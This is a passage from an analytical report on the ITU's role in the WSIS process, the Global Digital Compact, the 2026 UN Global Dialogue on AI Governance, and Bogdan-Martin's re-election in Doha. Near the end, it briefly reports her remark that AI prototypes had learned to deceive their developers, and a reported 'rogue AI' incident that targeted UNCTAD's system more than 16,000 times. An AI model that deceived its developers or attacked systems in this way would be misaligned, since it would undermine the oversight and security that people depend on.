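Diplomatic caution might explain the changes about Israel, an ITU member state, but not the objection to the logos. According to Birhane, the organizers would have accepted the slide if she had added hundreds of other companies, which suggests they worried about singling out these five.

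Birhane's wider complaint was about who gets to define "good". She counted 82 main-stage speakers on the event website, including 37 from industry, five from academia and three from civil society. Her count leaves out the smaller sessions and the WSIS meeting next door, and a summit on AI can hardly exclude the companies that build it. The ITU had also invited known critics of those companies, including Birhane herself and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. Still, the episode weakens Bogdan-Martin's description of the platform as neutral, because a neutral host would have let an invited critic name companies.

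### WSIS or new machinery for the Global Digital Compact

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, the main outcome of the Summit of the Future. The compact addresses many of the same subjects as WSIS, including connectivity, skills and human rights online, and adds commitments on AI and data. Governments then had to decide whether to carry it out through the WSIS bodies, most of which work from Geneva, or set up separate arrangements closer to UN headquarters in New York.

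In a speech to the WSIS meeting in May 2024, before the Compact was finished, Bogdan-Martin said that the UN could rely on "existing, well-functioning" processes for digital governance, and that WSIS and the Compact should complement each other. She said that companies and civil society already had a place in those processes, and that the Action Lines had proved flexible enough to cover new technologies.

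Cost is another argument, because many developing countries cannot afford to follow several sets of negotiations. A second system with its own meetings and reports would favour states with large delegations. UNGIS, the group that coordinates UN agencies on WSIS, had already matched the Compact's commitments to existing WSIS activities. In 2025 ECOSOC recommended that UNGIS draw up a road map to integrate those commitments into the WSIS architecture, according to *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation* from CADE, a project that helps civil society groups take part in digital policy.

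The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reports that the chair's summary of the July 2025 WSIS meeting found "strong consensus" that the WSIS Forum, the Internet Governance Forum and AI for Good were "indispensable" to carrying out the Compact. This is weak evidence of what governments in general wanted, since the ITU led the event and most people who disliked the WSIS process had little reason to attend.

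The case for new bodies is that WSIS has no scientific body to assess the evidence on AI, and that neither the Action Lines nor the ITU's mandate covers AI in general. The CSTD, which reviews WSIS, has only 43 members, whereas every UN member can speak in the General Assembly. An independent scientific panel and a dialogue open to all governments would fill these gaps and avoid the old dispute over whether the ITU should govern the internet.

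The argument for giving New York a stronger role is mainly about coordination. The ITU is one agency among many and has its own interests in the outcome, including its events and standards work. An office under the UN Secretary-General could arbitrate between agencies more credibly. But it might duplicate UNGIS, and it would need to call on the technical staff of the ITU, UNESCO and the other agencies.

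The two approaches suit different tasks. The WSIS bodies are well placed to organize training and extend networks, but it would have been hard to turn them into a source of independent scientific advice on AI. Bogdan-Martin welcomed the new scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in her foreword to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), after the General Assembly approved their terms in August 2025.

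### What resolution 80/173 decided

The General Assembly concluded the WSIS+20 review in New York on 17 December 2025. UN News' *At UN, nations pledge people-first digital future, tighter AI safeguards* reports that Bogdan-Martin told the meeting that WSIS grew out of a belief that digital innovation must reflect human needs. Governments adopted the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which gave the ITU and related bodies several tasks.

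| Task | Who carries it out | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|
| Assess gaps in funding for digital development and recommend improvements | A task force set up by the ITU, as UNGIS secretariat, with other agencies | CSTD, 2027 |
| Write a joint road map for WSIS and the Compact | UNGIS | CSTD, 2026 |
| Map the UN's existing AI training, then identify and fill gaps, including through a fellowship | The Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, consulting the Action Line facilitators | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 2026 |
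| Continue and strengthen UNGIS, with more UN bodies as members | UNGIS, with the ITU as secretariat | No date set |

The Assembly gave the WSIS side part of what it wanted on the Compact. It asked for a road map that would "strengthen coherence" between WSIS and the Compact and avoid duplication. ECOSOC had recommended going further and bringing the Compact's commitments into the WSIS structure. The Compact also keeps its own high-level review in 2027. The Assembly noted the creation of Gill's office in New York to help coordinate digital work across the UN, "working closely with existing mechanisms", but did not place it above or below UNGIS.

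In the four short paragraphs on AI, governments noted the Compact's approach to AI governance and the work under way on the scientific panel, and welcomed the Global Dialogue. They encouraged partnerships to give developing countries better access to AI training, open models and computing power. The paragraphs do not mention the ITU, AI for Good or the WSIS Forum. The Assembly gave the ITU no new authority over AI, but the ITU can still take part in this work because it leads the Inter-Agency Working Group with UNESCO and is an Action Line facilitator.

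The financing task force has a clearer link to the ITU. Paying for networks has been a problem for the WSIS process since the original summit, and this time the Assembly wanted "concrete recommendations". The Assembly also told the ITU to do the work "within existing resources", so the task force has no new money. ITU's *UNGIS Task Force on Strengthening Financial Mechanisms for Digital Development* shows that the group now exists. It can recommend and monitor, but development banks and governments will decide whether to pay.

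Some governments objected to the provisions on AI training during the negotiations. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that supporters saw the mapping and the fellowship as important for building AI skills, while others feared that both would duplicate existing work. This objection is weak against the mapping, because listing what each agency already offers is the obvious way to find duplication.

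It is stronger against the fellowship, which is for government officials and research programmes. The ITU already had an AI Skills Coalition with more than 50 partners, and Bogdan-Martin had said that one of its purposes was to train policymakers. The Assembly also named the fellowship as a remedy before anyone had done the mapping meant to show what was missing. But it told the working group to use "existing United Nations system-wide capacities", so the fellowship might combine current courses instead of adding another.

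## Geneva and Doha, 2026: the WSIS Forum beside the UN dialogue on AI governance

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the WSIS Forum and AI for Good. The UN General Assembly had set it up the previous August, and the ITU helped to organize it. Bogdan-Martin linked AI to WSIS in her speeches at the Dialogue's opening on 6 July and at the Forum two days later. In November ITU member states met in Doha, where they re-elected her and set the agency's work on AI for the next four years.

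| Event | Dates in July | Authority | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 6–7 | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | A summary by the co-chairs, and a second session in New York in May 2027 |
| AI for Good | 7–10 | An ITU event that states named in Resolution 214 | A technical group on AI agents, and the first meeting of a commission of leaders and executives |
| WSIS Forum | 6–10 | A UN agency event that the General Assembly asked to continue every year | Prizes, a report on submarine cables, and connectivity pledges above $100 billion |

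### What the Dialogue can do

UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create the Dialogue and an independent scientific panel on AI. They settled the details in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which they adopted without a vote. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) describes the Dialogue's purpose as exchanging best practices, sharing national experience and building common approaches, none of which involves making rules. The session ended with a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

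More than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The ITU argues for the Dialogue on the grounds that countries with advanced AI industries have written most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say.

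The panel, which supplies the evidence, has 40 members and must present one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year to the Dialogue, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa lead the panel. They published a preliminary report a week before the Geneva session, and the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside an hour on the first morning for them to present it.

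In the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report the panel's estimate that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel also found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence.

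That left governments to decide what to do, and they may not have long to do it through the Dialogue. The General Assembly has so far authorized only one more session, although the panel has a three-year remit.

### The ITU in the joint secretariat

The ITU, UNESCO, Guterres's executive office and Gill's digital office in New York formed the secretariat. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the first session. In its March 2026 report on Resolution 214, the ITU says it also took an active part in selecting the panel's members and worked with its co-chairs to set up working groups. The ITU drew on other agencies through the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI.

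This gave the ITU a role in the arrangements but no control over the outcome. Guterres invited the governments, and the two ambassadors worked with the secretariat on consultations about the programme.

The Dialogue came to Geneva because of AI for Good, Zhao's separate summit, rather than the WSIS Forum. When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, governments were due to start the talks at the 2026 summit, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. The Forum was held alongside the summit because Bogdan-Martin had moved the two ITU events into the same week in 2024.

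### 6 July: WSIS as a precedent

In her speech to the opening ceremony, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Bogdan-Martin compared the UN's response to AI with its response to the internet. The internet began reaching homes in the early 1990s, she said, but a decade passed before governments and others met in Geneva for WSIS to discuss how to make it inclusive. She said the UN "has moved much faster" this time, noting that generative AI had become mainstream only three years earlier.

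Her dates are right, but she starts counting late, which makes the UN look faster. The ITU held its first AI summit in 2017, and Zhao said there that Guterres already wanted an advisory committee on AI. The UN took nine years from that summit to bring governments together in the Dialogue.

At Geneva in 2003, governments negotiated a declaration and a plan with eleven fields of work, while the Dialogue produced a summary of what people had said. Convening a discussion is quicker than negotiating a plan, so the comparison makes the UN look faster than it was.

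The technology itself might be a fairer test of speed. If the panel's estimate held for the three years Bogdan-Martin counted, the software tasks AI agents could handle doubled in size five to nine times before the Dialogue met. The internet also grew quickly in the 1990s, but governments at WSIS worried mostly about who lacked it and had no need to ask whether its builders could control it. WSIS is therefore a useful precedent for bringing poorer countries and civil society into a discussion of technology, but much less useful for deciding what to do about systems that may be unsafe.

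### 8 July: the "operational engine"

Bogdan-Martin said more about AI at the 2026 Forum than either she or Zhao had in the opening speeches of 2017, 2019 and 2024. In *WSIS Forum 2026* (2026), she told the inaugural session that holding the three events together was "not a coincidence" and called for "a new kind of WSIS". She gave the WSIS community three priorities for the years to 2035: to connect the 2.2 billion people still offline, to close a $2.8 trillion financing gap, and to develop countries' skills and means to use AI, so that unequal access to it would not deepen the existing digital divide.

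She also called WSIS the "operational engine" of the Global Digital Compact. Her evidence was that UN agencies had matched every major commitment in the Compact to one of the Action Lines, but this does not show that anyone has the money or staff to carry out those commitments.

The claim has some support outside the ITU. According to the ITU's report on the General Assembly's review in December 2025, Guy Ryder, speaking for Guterres, also presented WSIS as a structure for putting commitments into practice. This is reasonable for networks, skills and school connections, because the agencies that lead the Action Lines already run programmes in these areas.

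It describes AI governance poorly, because the Compact's main innovations on AI, the panel and the Dialogue, work under a separate resolution. In the negotiations on the twenty-year review, the EU and others wanted to stay consistent with the Compact's approach to AI governance, and Global Partners Digital (2025) found that the outcome largely followed their view. Governments could have given the WSIS process a bigger part in governing AI but mostly did not.

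### What the Forum added to the Dialogue

The schedule made it hard for the Forum to influence the Dialogue. Forum sessions began on 6 July, but Bogdan-Martin opened the inaugural session the day after the Dialogue ended. She told participants that having AI for Good next door was a chance to "turn proximity into partnership", which suggests the partnership still had to be built.

The one formal link was a report on the UN's AI training, which resolution 80/173 had asked the Inter-Agency Working Group to provide for the first Dialogue. Neither the ITU's press releases on the week nor CADE's account of the co-chairs' summary mentions such a report, so it is unclear whether the working group presented one. In any case, UN agencies would have produced it, rather than the people who attend the Forum.

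In its 2025 report on AI governance, the ITU proposed "Ten Pillars for AI Governance" as a "valuable input" to the UN dialogue. That text came from the AI Governance Dialogue at AI for Good in July 2025.

In March 2026, the ITU secretariat told the Council that it had requested extra money for AI, while its report on the WSIS review stayed within the existing budget. The ITU (2026) reports that the Council later divided more than 11 million Swiss francs of savings among several purposes, including short-term staff for AI for Good. The March report on the agency's AI work mentions the Forum in one sentence, as a place to discuss AI in development.

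Most of the Forum's own business concerned subjects other than AI. Tanner and colleagues list roadmaps for the Action Lines, revised indicators and a new reporting cycle. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) adds refugee connectivity, the prizes and the cable report. It also announced that pledges to the agency's Partner2Connect programme had passed $100 billion, two days after Bogdan-Martin had put them at just over $82 billion. The pledges come from companies and governments, and the total does not measure how many networks have been built.

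The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human rights groups, had asked for the Forum to produce concrete outcomes, including action plans on the governance of new technologies, rather than general dialogue. It made this request in its submission to the consultations, according to CADE's *The Global Network Initiative calls for action-focused, rights-based approach at WSIS Forum*.

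The best case for the Forum is that it offered what governments most wanted. The Dialogue's consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank training and other capacity-building first. This is the Forum's traditional subject, and Bogdan-Martin was answering a real demand when she made it her main point about AI. But most of the other groups ranked safety first, and the Forum had little to offer on safety.

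### Safety in the speeches and the interview

In her 6 July speech, Bogdan-Martin called AI "perhaps the most consequential" technology yet and spoke of putting humanity at its core. In her 8 July speech, she noted that cybersecurity and AI appeared side by side in the Forum's programme. Neither speech, in its prepared text, discusses dangerous capabilities or the loss of human control over AI.

At the Dialogue, Guterres set out four priorities, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons. Of the four priorities, Bogdan-Martin concentrated on capacity.

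In 2025 Bogdan-Martin told the AI for Good audience that AI prototypes had learned to deceive their developers. In July 2026 she gave an interview at AI for Good to GZERO Media, which covers international politics and made the programme in partnership with Microsoft. "The warnings around artificial intelligence are real," she said, adding that the opportunities were too. She called for guardrails and wanted countries to move "from principles to practice".

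The interview is franker than the speeches, but GZERO's summary lists the concerns discussed as jobs, unequal access, trust, security and governance, and does not include loss of control. Her job probably partly explains her emphasis. A host of 163 delegations has reason to keep to subjects on which they agree, and the ITU has training and connectivity programmes but no mandate over the most capable models.

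The ITU came closest to addressing control of AI at AI for Good, where it announced a focus group on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The group will work on digital identity for agents and on ways to keep their behaviour accountable. This work suits the ITU because it involves setting standards, which could help a bank or a phone company check which agent it is dealing with if companies adopt them.

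AI for Good also gained more powerful advisers. On 2 July Bogdan-Martin launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce. Tanner and colleagues describe a body of about 44 people, including heads of state, UN officials and company executives. Its members include executives from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, three of the five companies on the slide that Abeba Birhane had refused to remove a year earlier. The commission first met at the AI summit on 8 July, the day of the Forum's inaugural session, and made people without internet access its priority, which has been a WSIS subject since 2003.

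### Re-election and the American position

The Plenipotentiary Conference opened in Doha on 9 November. Three days later Bogdan-Martin won a second term with 164 of 173 votes. She had no challengers, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*, so the result is weak evidence of what states thought of her approach to AI.

The other results were awkward for an agency that stresses inclusion. Estonia's Nele Leosk defeated the incumbent director of the development bureau, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe. Alexander (2026) points out in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that no African now holds any of the five elected posts.

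The United States sponsored Bogdan-Martin's candidacy, and Neenan (2026), in *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU*, calls her its preferred candidate. But the US opposes the kind of global AI rules she described hopefully in 2023. At the Security Council in September 2025, it spoke against the new Dialogue the day before its launch. In February 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In Geneva that July, the US sent a more junior adviser, Katie Strickland, who talked about AI adoption and economic growth.

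These positions conflict less than they seem to. The US needs the ITU for radio frequencies and satellite orbits, which are worth billions of dollars to American companies and matter to its armed forces. It also won seats in Doha on the Council and on the board that interprets the Radio Regulations. And it wants to keep the agency out of the hands of Russia and China, which have favoured more government control of the internet. Alexander, who writes for a Washington think tank and once led US work on internet oversight, sees the elections as a win for the democracies on that question.

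Bogdan-Martin's programme also suits the US government fairly well. Training officials, extending networks and writing voluntary standards all help countries adopt AI without binding any American company. This fit is an inference from the two positions. There is no public evidence that the US shaped her speeches, and the ITU Constitution forbids her to take instructions from any government. If she pressed for binding rules on AI, American support would be harder to keep.

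### The Internet Society's objections

Some of the strongest resistance to a wider role for the ITU came from the Internet Society, a non-profit with close ties to the engineers who write internet standards. In its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), it urged states not to extend the ITU's mandate into work that companies, engineers, academics and civil society already manage with governments, particularly internet standards and decisions about network design. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, the Society also opposed reopening the International Telecommunication Regulations, recalling that a 2012 conference had split over the internet.

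Its main argument is that the present system works. This is persuasive for internet addresses and protocols, because the bodies in charge have decades of experience, but it applies only partly to AI. The ITU is one of several organizations working on technical standards, and with more than 470 AI standards and related publications finished or under way, it could easily duplicate others' work. There is no equally established international body to protect when it comes to controlling powerful AI systems. But that is a weak reason to choose the ITU, where only governments vote on policy and most of the expertise is in telecommunications.

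Alexander thought that battles over internet governance were fading. But she wrote this a week before the conference ended, and states had submitted proposals on internet identifiers, domain name security and the economics of connecting networks.

### What states decided on AI and WSIS

The conference closed on 27 November. Of the 179 states that took part, 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain its decisions. According to *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026), they agreed that the ITU should promote the "secure and interoperable" use of AI, support international standards and best practices that make networks more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills.

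Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes this as an expansion of the ITU's AI work. That may be right, since "secure" use could cover more than the network studies in Resolution 214. But the three tasks are close to the agency's existing work, and the published list gives it no authority over AI developers. The exact limits depend on wording the public cannot yet read, because the ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorized users.

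Arete News also reported that OpenAI had notified UNCTAD, one of the Forum's organizers, of activity targeting the agency's system more than 16,000 times. The outlet called it a "rogue AI" incident. UNCTAD responded by calling for mandatory reporting, which training courses and network standards would not have provided.

The outcome on WSIS is even less clear. Resolution 140, which defines the ITU's role in the WSIS process, was due for review in Doha, but it is not on the published list of priorities. Pre-conference documents suggest modest changes. The Council had passed on the secretariat's analysis of which ITU resolutions needed updating after the General Assembly's review. According to the Russian Federation's *Proposed revision of Council Resolution 1332 on the ITU role* (2026), the secretariat had concluded that the General Assembly's review brought no new mandates and that the gaps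 concerned "specificity and clarity".

Russia's text was only a draft, which it submitted to the Council in April. Russia wanted the ITU to quickly take on the tasks the General Assembly had set, in particular the Action Line roadmaps and the recommendations on financing due in 2027. It also proposed a special segment at each Forum on the ITU's achievements in carrying out WSIS. The draft cited a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI as background, but it described the Forum's purpose in the usual terms, as discussion and sharing best practice.
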